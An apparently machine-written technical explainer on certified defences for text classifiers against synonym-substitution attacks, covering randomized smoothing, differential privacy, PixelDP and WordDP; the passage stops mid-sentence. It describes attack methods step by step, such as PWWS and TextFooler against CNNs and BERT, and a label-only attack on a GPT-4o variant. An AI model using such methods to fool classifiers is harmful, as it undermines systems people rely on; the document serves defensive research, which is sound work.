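# Certifying text classifiers against word substitution with differential privacy

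## What is a word-substitution attack, and what would it mean to prove a classifier safe from one?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. A word-substitution attack changes the label by replacing words in the input with synonyms. A certified defence proves, for a particular input, that no such replacement can change the label. Some certified defences use mathematics from differential privacy, a theory that computer scientists developed to hide individual records in a database.

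*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes text in short overlapping windows, correctly labelled the review negative. A search program then changed "found" to "discovered", and the network labelled the new version positive, although any reader would still see that it was negative.

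### What the attacker may do

To prove a classifier safe, we must specify exactly which substitutions the attacker can make. This usually starts with a synonym set for each word, which contains the word itself and every word the attacker may replace it with. Researchers build these sets automatically. Jia and colleagues represent words as vectors, in a space adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart, and allow up to eight nearest neighbours of each word. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a similar space but allows every word whose similarity to the original word exceeds a threshold.

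The attacker can also replace at most L words, and can't insert, delete or reorder any. The reachable sentences are those the attacker can produce under these rules, including the original. Real attackers may use words outside any list of allowed substitutes, but a proof has to start from a fixed set.

If 20 words in a review each have a synonym set of five members, the original and four alternatives, an attacker who may change all 20 can reach 5^20 sentences, about 95 trillion. Checking them all at a thousand classifications a second would take roughly 3,000 years. If the attacker may change at most three words (L = 3), the same review has 76,081 reachable sentences, few enough for a computer to check them all. This count is the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of the number of ways to pick k of the 20 words times 4^k. With L = 5 it rises to 17 million. For whole reviews with no limit on L, checking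 every variant is infeasible. Jia and colleagues calculated a median of 10^31 variants, and a maximum of 10^271, for the reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews. Ye and colleagues mainly study this unlimited case, and *S-GBT* (2026) still uses the same kind of reachable set.

When synonym sets are built from nearest neighbours, a synonym of a word's synonym may be missing from the word's own set. For example, "good" might have "decent" in its set, and "decent" might have "passable", while "passable" is missing from the set of "good". In a closed synonym class, all the words share the same synonym set, so swapping one for another leaves the set unchanged. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the defence WordDP, assumes that all synonyms fall into closed classes. Ye and colleagues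 make the weaker assumption that the relation is symmetric, meaning that if one word is in another's set, the reverse also holds.

If every set were closed, an easy defence would be to replace each word with one fixed representative of its class before classifying, so that no swap within a class could have any effect. Jia and colleagues examined this defence using their own synonym sets. When they joined all the chains of neighbours in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours. A classifier built this way would be immune to the attack, but it would be nearly useless for film reviews because it would treat "good" and "bad" as the same word.

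### How attacks find the right words

The attacker doesn't have to try every reachable sentence, because one that fools the classifier is enough. Most attack programs estimate which words most affect the classifier's output and try synonyms for those first.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each word, PWWS picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how far that probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. PWWS ranks the words by the drop their chosen synonyms cause, weighted by saliency, and replaces them in that order until the label changes. On IMDB, the attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 86.55%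 to 5.50% while replacing under 4% of the words.

TextFooler, the attack of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs no view of the network's internals, only its predictions and their confidence scores. It works as follows:

- Delete each word in turn and record how much the prediction changes. Rank the words by this number and drop function words such as "the".
- For the top word, collect up to 50 close synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence close to its former meaning, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model.
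- If any candidate flips the label, take the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise take the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence and go on to the next word.

Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT (a pretrained language model from 2018) was 68.3% accurate on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

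When Ye and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, accuracy dropped from 91% to 20.1%. In Jin and colleagues' own earlier run on that dataset, it fell to 13.6% with about 6% of the words changed. Larger and later models are also vulnerable, and attackers can succeed with less information. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked a small 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o using only the label it returned, not its confidence scores. They flipped the label of 71.7% of short film reviews within 50 queries per text.

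Some of these successes may be unfair, since a bad synonym can change what a review means. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, PWWS flips the classifier's label from positive to negative by replacing "funny" with "laughable", and a human reader might also be unsure of the label. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered reviews that had fooled BERT. The volunteers gave the original label only 70.4% of the time for short reviews, compared with 90.6% for the much longer IMDB reviews. The test used just 50 reviews of each kind, but it suggests that synonym lists are a rough approximation of "same meaning", particularly in short texts where one word carries much of the sentiment, and any faults in a list also affect a proof that relies on it.

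### Surviving an attack and being certified

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that keep their correct label against a particular search program with a particular query limit. A certificate is a proof, for one input X, that the classifier f gives f(X′) = f(X) for every reachable sentence X′. Certified accuracy is instead the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified for a stated attack size. It requires correctness because a classifier can be provably stable in giving the wrong answer.

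The number one would really like to know is the share of inputs that stay correct on all reachable sentences. Accuracy under attack can only overestimate it, since the search may have missed something. Certified accuracy can only underestimate it, since the proof may have been too cautious. Jia and colleagues report both for two CNNs on IMDB:

| Training method | Accuracy under a search attack | Certified accuracy |
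|---|---|---|
| Extra training examples with random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training aimed at the certificate itself | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure on the test sample is known almost exactly for the second network, but for the first it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. We can't tell from these two bounds whether the first network is as fragile as the worse bound implies or the method of proof is too loose to show otherwise.

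Computing the answer exactly would close the gap, but exact computation can be too slow. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a related quantity, the distance in word-vector space from a text to the nearest point where the network changes its label. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods are too slow for networks of realistic size. The paper therefore brackets the distance in the same way, using a search for successful attacks to bound it from above and a proof to bound it from below. In the paper's illustration, the proof covers replacing "strange" with "odd", but "timeless" falls between the two bounds, so the proof cannot rule out a change of label.

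A defence that researchers have tested only against known attacks offers no such lower bound. The test covers only the sentences those attacks tried, and a better search can try others. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that most early defences for image classifiers were broken soon after publication. One of them, distillation, trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Its proposers presented it as robust, but a later attack broke it. For text, Jia and colleagues cite a similar case, a defence against character-level changes whose designers trained it on the output of a fast attack because a thorough one would have taken too long. A slower search still fooled the resulting models. Even against the attack used in training, the benefit can be small. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with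 TextFooler's examples added to the data, TextFooler still reduced its accuracy on short reviews to 18.7%, compared with 11.5% before retraining.

### Averaging over random changes

Jia and colleagues obtain a certificate by bounding every intermediate value in the network, layer by layer, and these bounds have to fit the network's design. Smoothing needs only the outputs of an ordinary trained model, called the base classifier.

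Given a sentence X, one makes many randomly altered copies, for instance by swapping random words for related ones or blanking them out. The base classifier scores each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average score. In symbols, if Z is a random alteration of X and f_c(Z) is the score of label c, the smoothed score is

g_c(X) = E[f_c(Z)],

where E stands for the average over all possible alterations. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, each copy casts one vote for one label, so that g_c(X) is just the probability that the base classifier answers c.

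Averaging helps because the attacker no longer controls exactly what the base classifier receives. If they change "found" to "discovered", many of the altered copies will contain neither word, or will contain "found" anyway. The substitution therefore moves the averages by a limited amount, and the right kind of randomness makes it possible to calculate that limit. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier is still as easy to fool as before.

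There are too many possible alterations to compute the exact average, just as there are too many to check exhaustively. Monte Carlo estimation instead draws n of them at random and averages their scores. A certificate has to allow for the error in this estimate, so it uses a confidence interval. This is a range around the estimate, computed by a rule that captures the true average with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

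Wang and colleagues, for WordDP, get their interval from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the probability that their mean lies t or more away from the true average to at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With C labels there are C averages to estimate, so the probability that at least one of them is off by t or more is at most 2C·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 1 − η, where η is the desired confidence, and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval:

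t = √( ln(2C / (1 − η)) / (2n) ).

For two classes at 99% confidence, 2C/(1 − η) is 4/0.01 = 400, and ln 400 is about 5.99. With n = 100 samples, t = √(5.99/200), or about 0.17. With n = 1,000, it is √(5.99/2,000), or about 0.055. If the estimated score for "positive" is 0.80, then at this confidence level the true score is between 0.63 and 0.97 with 100 samples, and between 0.745 and 0.855 with 1,000. Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs of the base classifier. This is one reason smoothed defences need so much computation.

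When each copy casts a single vote, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, can give a much tighter bound. If all 100 votes go to one label, its one-sided 99% lower bound is about 0.955, while the formula above gives 0.83. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes how Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use the interval. They pick the leading label from a first batch of samples, then compute the lower bound on its probability from a separate batch, so that a label that led the first batch by chance doesn't get an inflated bound. The procedure can also abstain if the leading label isn't clearly ahead of the runner-up. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes such an abstention in its certificates for large language models.

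Certificates from smoothing carry a small risk of error because the defender estimates the true average by sampling. At 99% confidence, up to one run in a hundred may produce an interval that misses the true average, and a certificate based on it could be wrong. If the interval does contain the true values, the guarantee holds for every sentence the attacker can reach.

### Differential privacy

We still have to choose the randomness so that we can calculate how far the averages move. Differential privacy already provides a theory for this, and its standard example is a survey with an embarrassing yes/no question.

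In randomised response, each person asked a yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads he answers truthfully. On tails he tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. He therefore reports "yes" with probability 3/4 if his true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. Either report is weak evidence about any one person, because it is only three times as likely under one true answer as under the other.

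The general definition puts a cap on that factor. Call two databases neighbouring inputs if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring inputs d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Randomised response satisfies this definition with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and δ = 0. The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. A positive δ allows for rare events in which the probability ratio exceeds e^ε. If the survey form printed the respondent's true answer, stamped as true, one time in a hundred, no finite ε would be enough with δ = 0, because a stamped "yes" is impossible for someone whose true answer is no. The procedure would still satisfy the definition with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.01. Smaller ε and δ mean that the output depends less on any single record.

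By the definition of differential privacy, any computation on the output of A keeps the same ε and δ, as long as it doesn't go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. For a fixed function h, it holds because h(A(d)) lands in T exactly when A(d) lands in the set of outputs that h sends to T, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues rely on this property to make their image defence, PixelDP, work with networks of any design. Layers after the noise do only post-processing, provided that they have no side connection to the unaltered input.

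The other is group privacy, which extends the guarantee from one changed record to several. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(kε). This bound can be exact. If three respondents' true answers are all "yes" in one database and all "no" in the other, the probability of three reported yeses is 27/64 in the first case and 1/64 in the second, a ratio of 3³. With a positive δ, the additive terms also accumulate, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

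To defend a text classifier with differential privacy, Wang and colleagues treat the sentence as the database and each word as a record. They adapted the idea from Lecuyer and colleagues, who had done the same with images and pixels. Differential privacy limits how much changing a record can alter the output, and a short theorem turns this into a limit on what an attacker can achieve by substituting words. The sentence is not secret, and the method does not affect the privacy of the training data, which differential privacy usually protects in machine learning.

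Randomised response is a crude defence of this kind. Suppose "found" and "discovered" form a closed synonym class of two. Before classifying, the defence keeps the original word with probability 3/4 and switches to the other with probability 1/4. An attacker's swap then changes the probability of any randomised sentence by a factor of at most three, and by post-processing the same bound applies to any label the base classifier returns. With ten such words and L = 10, however, the factor grows to 3^10 = 59,049, which is too large to give any protection. Wang and colleagues instead set the privacy budget in advance and count any two reachable sentences as neighbours, so a single ε covers the whole attack. Word-by-word noise would have to be much stronger to achieve this. To keep the total ε at 1 across ten words, each word can have an ε of only 0.1, which lowers the probability of keeping the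 original word from 0.75 to about 0.525.

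## Why does differential privacy limit what an attacker can do?

Differential privacy limits the probability of each outcome, whereas a smoothed classifier compares averages. PixelDP, the image defence of Lecuyer and colleagues, connects the two with a short lemma. The only part of the proof specific to images is the rule for which inputs count as neighbours, so the proof also works for text.

Let x be the original input and x′ any input the attacker can make from it. A randomised procedure A adds noise, runs a network and gives each label k a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is again the average over the noise, g_k(x) = E[A_k(x)]. Suppose A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, with x and x′ as neighbouring inputs.

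### Private scores have stable averages

The lemma of Lecuyer and colleagues is that, for every label k,

g_k(x) ≤ e^ε · g_k(x′) + δ.

To prove it, write the average as an integral. For any random score between 0 and 1,

E[A_k(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A_k(x) > t) dt.

For example, a score that is always 0.7 exceeds every t below 0.7 and none above it, so the integral is 0.7. "The score exceeds t" is an event, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it:

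P(A_k(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A_k(x′) > t) + δ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the lemma. If the scores ran from 0 to b instead, the last term would be bδ. The scores must have an upper limit when δ is positive, because otherwise a rare event could have an enormous score and shift the average by any amount.

δ doesn't make this bound any less certain, although people often read it as the probability that a privacy guarantee fails. At worst, the rare event moves a score from 0 to 1, which changes the average by at most δ, and the lemma already includes that amount. The same idea is still in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes randomised smoothing as a way to certify the averages of bounded functions when an attacker shifts the distribution of inputs.

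### The certificate

Suppose label k leads on the original input, and let i be any other label. Since x and x′ are neighbours in both directions, we can apply the lemma twice, once to limit how far the leader can fall and once to limit how far the other label can rise:

g_k(x′) ≥ (g_k(x) − δ) / e^ε

g_i(x′) ≤ e^ε · g_i(x) + δ.

Label k still wins on x′ if the leader's lowest possible score is above the other label's highest possible score:

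(g_k(x) − δ) / e^ε > e^ε · g_i(x) + δ.

Multiplying by e^ε and then adding δ to both sides gives the condition

g_k(x) > e^(2ε) · g_i(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

If this holds for the runner-up, it holds for every other label too. The condition depends only on the scores for the original input, so the defender can check it once without looking at any altered input.

With two classes and pure privacy, the scores add up to 1 and the condition becomes g_k(x) > e^(2ε)(1 − g_k(x)), or

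g_k(x) > e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)).

The top score must exceed 0.731 at ε = 0.5, 0.881 at ε = 1, and 0.953 at ε = 1.5. Lecuyer and colleagues ran their main experiments with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, which would raise the two-class threshold from 0.881 to 0.903.

### A sharper condition for pure privacy

The certificate assumes that the leader's score falls as far as possible while the runner-up's rises as far as possible, but often both can't happen together. For example, if two classes have scores of 0.85 and 0.15 and ε = 1, the bounds above say the leader could fall to 0.85/e ≈ 0.31 and the runner-up could rise to 0.15e ≈ 0.41. These add up to only 0.72, but the two scores must add up to 1. Since the runner-up can't rise above 0.41, the leader can't fall below 0.59, so it still wins even though 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.881.

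To make use of this, apply the lemma to 1 − A_k(x), the score that goes to all the labels other than k. This quantity also lies between 0 and 1, and it is post-processing of a private output, so with δ = 0

1 − g_k(x′) ≤ e^ε (1 − g_k(x)), and therefore g_k(x′) ≥ 1 − e^ε (1 − g_k(x)).

Combining this with the upper bound e^ε · g_i(x) on the runner-up, k keeps its lead if 1 − e^ε(1 − g_k(x)) > e^ε · g_i(x), which rearranges to

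g_k(x) − g_i(x) > 1 − e^(−ε).

For two classes, this means that the top score must exceed 1 − e^(−ε)/2.

| ε | Threshold from PixelDP's condition | Threshold from the sharper condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.816 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.888 |

For two classes, ε alone cannot give a better guarantee. Suppose a procedure outputs "positive" with probability 0.816 on x and 0.5 on x′. The probability of "negative" rises from 0.184 to 0.5, a factor of e, and the probability of "positive" changes by a smaller factor, so the procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1 even though an attacker can force a tie by replacing x with x′.

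With many classes, PixelDP's condition is sometimes the better of the two. Suppose the leader has 0.40, the runner-up has 0.04, and dozens of other labels share the rest. At ε = 1, PixelDP's condition holds because 0.04 · e² is about 0.30, which is less than 0.40. The sharper condition fails because the gap of 0.36 is less than 0.632. A defender can accept a prediction that passes either condition. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a defence for text, does the equivalent by computing the largest attack that each condition allows and keeping the larger. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives the same pair of formulas for images with Laplace noise.

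### Where PixelDP puts the noise

PixelDP measures the size of an attack by a norm of the change to the image. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes to the pixel values, and the 2-norm is the straight-line distance. We write r for the size of the largest attack the noise has to cover.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ of the computation before it, defined here as the most that the computation's output can change per unit of change in the image. An attack of size r therefore moves the pre-noise values by at most Δr in total. Laplace noise has a density at z proportional to e^(−|z|/s), so the attack changes the density of any noisy result by a factor of at most e^(Δr/s). Setting s = Δr/ε makes this factor e^ε, which gives pure differential privacy. Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δr/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε up to 1. With ε = 1, δ =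 0.05, Δ = 1 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.25, compared with a pixel range of 0 to 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues considered four places for the noise:

- In the image itself, where the sensitivity is simply 1.
- After the network's first layer. This layer is usually linear, so its sensitivity is a norm of its weight matrix.
- Deeper in the network. Here one has to multiply the sensitivities of successive layers, and the bound gets looser with each one. Some common layers, such as batch normalisation, don't seem to allow a useful bound at all.
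- In a separate auto-encoder, a small network trained to reproduce its own input, which sits in front of the classifier.

Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding noise early, where sensitivity is easy to calculate, because the privacy guarantee then holds through all the later layers by post-processing. They applied this to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, by putting a noisy auto-encoder in front of Inception-v3, a large image classifier that Google had already trained. The classifier then needed only a short round of further training, and they didn't have to analyse its structure.

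The proof requires noise only at prediction time, but a network trained without noise predicts poorly when noise is added. When Lecuyer and colleagues left it out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero. If training adds noise after the first layer, the network can learn larger weights in that layer, making the noise small relative to the layer's output. Larger weights also raise the sensitivity and invalidate the guarantee, so Lecuyer and colleagues rescaled the weights during training to keep the sensitivity at or below a fixed value.

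### Larger attacks

For a fixed amount of noise, the guarantee weakens as the attack gets larger. In both noise formulas, ε is proportional to the attack size r, so doubling r doubles ε. This is a version of group privacy for attacks measured by a norm.

The Gaussian formula also keeps δ fixed as the attack grows, whereas δ increases under the general rule for group privacy. Suppose the noise gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for attacks of size 0.1. For size 0.2, the formula gives ε = 1 with δ still at 0.05. The general rule, which assumes nothing about the type of noise, also gives ε = 1 but raises δ to 0.05(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.13. This increase is easy to overlook. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) corrects several applications of group privacy that had omitted a factor of k, the number of changed records, from the term for δ.

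Instead of testing a single attack size, the defender can find the largest one that a given prediction survives. For Laplace noise with Δ = 1, we substitute ε = r/s into the two pure-privacy conditions and solve for r:

PixelDP's condition: r < (s/2) · ln( g_k(x) / g_i(x) )

Sharper condition: r < −s · ln( 1 − g_k(x) + g_i(x) ).

With two classes and a top score of 0.95, the first condition allows attacks up to 1.47s and the second allows attacks up to 2.30s. As the top score approaches 1, the second limit approaches twice the first. For two classes and a top score of p, the second limit is s · ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which matches the Laplace bound in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020). That bound is tight, meaning that no larger attack size would be safe for every base classifier with that top score.

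### Sampling error

The certificate depends on the true averages, but the defender can only estimate them. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore replace the leader's average on the left of the condition with the lower end of its confidence interval, and the runner-up's average on the right with the upper end of its interval. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes this replacement as standard practice.

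Too few samples can make a certificate impossible. With two classes, pure privacy, ε = 1 and Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence, the estimated top score must exceed the threshold of 0.881 by the half-width of the confidence interval. With 1,000 samples, the half-width is 0.055, so the score must exceed about 0.936. With 100 samples, the score would have to exceed 1.05, so no prediction could pass. Under the sharper condition, 100 samples would be just enough to certify a prediction with an estimated score above 0.989.

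Going from two labels to 1,000 increases the half-width of the intervals by a factor of only about 1.4. Lecuyer and colleagues also tried counting one vote from each noisy copy instead of using graded scores. This gave higher certified accuracy, partly because the intervals for votes are tighter, but slightly lower accuracy under attack.

In ordinary uses of differential privacy, releasing hundreds of noisy answers about the same database uses up the privacy budget, because the noise averages out and exposes the data. PixelDP averages the noise out on purpose, to estimate the true average, which is a fixed number for each input. The estimate isn't differentially private, but it doesn't need to be, because the lemma concerns the true average. An attacker could still exploit the small chance of a false certificate by submitting the same altered input many times or by gaining control of the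 source of randomness.

### Results on images

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image collections in 2018, when no certified defence had worked on anything as large as ImageNet. With noise set for 2-norm attacks of size 0.1, they report about 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3% on ImageNet and from 95.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10. (The paper's summary swaps these two losses.) Noise set for larger attacks reduced accuracy much more, to 57.7% on ImageNet for attacks of size 0.3 and 37.7% for size 1.

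An attack of size 0.1, spread evenly over the roughly 268,000 values in one of these ImageNet pictures, changes each value by only about a twentieth of a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. In tests, the protection extended to larger attacks than the certificates covered. Under an attack of size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet network was 11% accurate, while the PixelDP version with noise set for attacks of size 0.1 stayed above 60%.

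The defence added at most 1.5% to training time on CIFAR-10. Prediction was much slower, because certifying an image typically took about 300 noisy runs, or 0.42 seconds compared with 0.01 for a single run. Without a certificate, 25 runs were enough to predict the label.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* soon improved on these results, reporting 59% certified accuracy on ImageNet for 2-norm attacks up to 57/255 (about 0.22). It used a tight analysis of Gaussian noise, which Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) later derived from f-differential privacy in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*.

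### Private predictions and private training

Machine learning usually uses differential privacy to protect training data. In that case, the database is the training set, a record is one training example, and the private output is the trained model. Someone who inspects the model should learn little about whether any particular person's data was used to train it. In PixelDP, the private output is instead the set of scores for a single image at prediction time.

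Neither guarantee implies the other. A model trained with differential privacy can still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels, because the training limits each example's influence on the model, not each pixel's influence on a prediction. PixelDP does not limit what a model memorises from its training set.

In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) add noise to the inputs and hidden layers during training to protect the training data, then use noise at several layers to certify predictions. They prove each guarantee separately. They also point out that privacy and robustness conflict, because many robust models learn from adversarial examples built from the training data, and these examples can reveal which records the training set contained. Phan and colleagues therefore build their adversarial examples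 from records that already contain privacy noise.

### Does robustness imply privacy?

PixelDP uses differential privacy to prove robustness. But robustness in the ordinary sense, where the label has to stay the same, doesn't imply differential privacy. Suppose a deterministic classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.9 on x and 0.8 on x′. The label doesn't change, so the classifier is robust to this attack. But it outputs 0.9 with probability 1 on x and probability 0 on x′, so it doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε.

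Publishing only the label wouldn't fix this. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring inputs, including pairs on either side of the boundary between two labels. A classifier without randomness changes its answer completely at such a boundary, so it fails this requirement even if every input in the test set is far from the boundary.

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, obtain an exact equivalence by changing the definition of robustness. They treat a randomised classifier M as a function from inputs to probability distributions over labels, and measure the distance between two distributions by the Rényi divergence of order λ:

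D_λ(μ₁, μ₂) = (1/(λ − 1)) · log ∫ g₂ (g₁/g₂)^λ,

where g₁ and g₂ are the densities of μ₁ and μ₂. As λ grows without limit, this becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two densities, which is the quantity that pure differential privacy caps at ε. Their classifier is robust at an input x if D_λ(M(x′), M(x)) ≤ ε for every x′ within a chosen distance. If it is robust in this sense at every input, apart from a set that the data distribution produces with probability zero, then it satisfies Rényi differential privacy on those same inputs, and the reverse also holds.

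The proof is immediate because the two definitions now set the same limit on the same quantity. The result therefore doesn't mean that a classifier whose labels don't change under attack is private. Pinot and colleagues suggest two practical uses for the result. Designers of defences could borrow noise methods from the privacy literature, and programs for attacking classifiers could, with small changes, test claims of privacy.

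Statisticians have a more substantial answer to a related question about estimators, which are procedures that estimate a quantity, such as an average income, from a dataset. An estimator is robust if its answer stays accurate when an adversary corrupts some of the records. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone doesn't make an estimator private. Robustness guarantees make sense only for data from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, whereas privacy has to hold for any dataset. Privacy also limits the effect of changing ordinary records, not just outliers.

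A robust estimator can still serve as the raw material for a private one. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, return each possible answer t with probability proportional to

e^(−ε · len(t)/2),

where len(t) is the smallest number of records one would have to change for the estimator to give t. Changing one record alters len(t) by at most 1. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does their sum, which gives pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

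Suppose the estimator is the median of 101 different salaries. Ten records must change to move the median to the salary ten places higher. At ε = 1, the private version is therefore e^(−5) times, or about 0.7%, as likely to return that salary as it is to return the true median. The more robust the estimator, the more records must change to produce a badly wrong answer, and the less likely the private version is to return one.

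Asi and colleagues prove that when the quantity has few dimensions, the best private estimator has essentially the same error as the best estimator that tolerates about 1/ε corrupted records. Their construction can be very slow because computing len(t) may require searching many altered datasets. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives efficient versions for some problems, including estimating the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data. Researchers still use reductions in both directions between robustness and privacy, as in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026).

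### From pixels to words

PixelDP's noise works because a pixel is a number. Adding 0.1 to its brightness produces another valid pixel that looks much the same. Words have no such scale. If we numbered the dictionary alphabetically and added a little noise to the position of "found", we might get "founder" or "foundation", while "discovered" would be thousands of places away. As Zhang and colleagues point out, words as such have no numerical relationship to each other, so we can't measure a substitution in the 1-norm or 2-norm, and we have no sensitivity from which to set the noise.

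One could add noise to the vectors that represent words inside a network. The noise would have to cover the distance between a word and its furthest allowed synonym, and this distance varies from word to word. The noisy vector would also usually fall between words. Replacing it with the nearest word gives a readable sentence, but not always a sensible one. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) reports that strong noise of this kind is especially likely to turn words in crowded parts of the vector space into dissimilar words, because the same amount of noise moves them past their close neighbours.

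The lemma and the certificate, however, require only a rule for which inputs are neighbours and a random procedure whose output probabilities differ by a limited factor between neighbours. Because neither uses addition, Wang and colleagues kept both for WordDP and replaced the added noise with a random choice among whole sentences.

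## How does WordDP use the exponential mechanism to defend a classifier?

WordDP chooses whole sentences at random using the exponential mechanism, which works for any list of options, whether or not they are numbers. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) introduced the mechanism for auctions. A seller who wants to keep the bids private can't just add noise to the best price, because a slight increase can take the revenue from its maximum to zero. If the only buyer will pay up to £10, raising the price from £10 to £10.01 loses the sale.

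### A private choice among three options

Suppose eleven people each vote for one of three restaurants, A, B and C. A gets five votes, B four and C two. Announcing the winner without randomness would break differential privacy, because if one person switched from A to B, the probability of announcing B would jump from 0 to 1.

Adding noise to each count and announcing the highest would work, but it can add more noise than necessary. *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* gives the example of a poll on 10,000 books where people can vote for as many as they like. One person can then affect every count, so publishing all the counts privately takes 10,000 times as much noise, even though the organisers want only the winner.

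The exponential mechanism picks one option at random, with probability proportional to

exp( ε · u / (2Δ) ),

where u is the option's utility, a score for how good a choice it would be. Here the utility is the number of votes. Δ is the sensitivity, the most that any one option's utility can change between neighbouring inputs. If one person changes their vote, no count moves by more than 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 1 the three weights are e^2.5, e^2 and e^1, or 12.18, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their total of 22.29 gives A a probability of 55%, B 33% and C 12%.

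If one person switches from A to C, the counts become four, four and three. C's probability rises from 12.2% to 23.3%, a factor of 1.91, which is within the allowed factor of e, or about 2.72. It rises both because C's weight grows by a factor of e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65 and because the total of the weights falls by a factor of 1.16. In general, each effect can contribute a factor of at most e^(ε/2), which is why the formula includes a 2. Ted notes that the 2 is unnecessary if a change to the input always moves all the utilities in the same direction, but here one count goes down as another goes up.

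Asi and colleagues' private median is also an exponential mechanism, with −len(t) as the utility.

### The same rule for sentences

For an input X, Wang and colleagues use as candidates all the sentences that the attacker can reach with at most L substitutions, including X itself. L therefore sets both the size of attack that the certificate covers and how heavily the defence alters its own input. For the review with 20 replaceable words and four alternatives for each, 96% of the candidates at L = 3 have exactly three changed words.

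Let f(X) be the list of scores that the base classifier gives to the labels. The utility of a candidate X′ is

u(X′) = e^(−‖f(X′) − f(X)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the scores. A candidate that leaves every score unchanged has a utility of 1, and the utility falls as the scores move. Wang and colleagues chose this function to favour sentences that have little effect on the prediction. Meaning matters only through the synonym sets, so a clumsy synonym gets a high utility if the classifier happens to be indifferent to it.

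Wang and colleagues take the distance between two lists of scores to lie between 0 and 1, although it can reach 2 when one adds up the changes for every label. On their assumption, every utility lies between 1/e and 1. No substitution can then change a utility by more than 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, and they use this number as Δ. Each candidate has the weight

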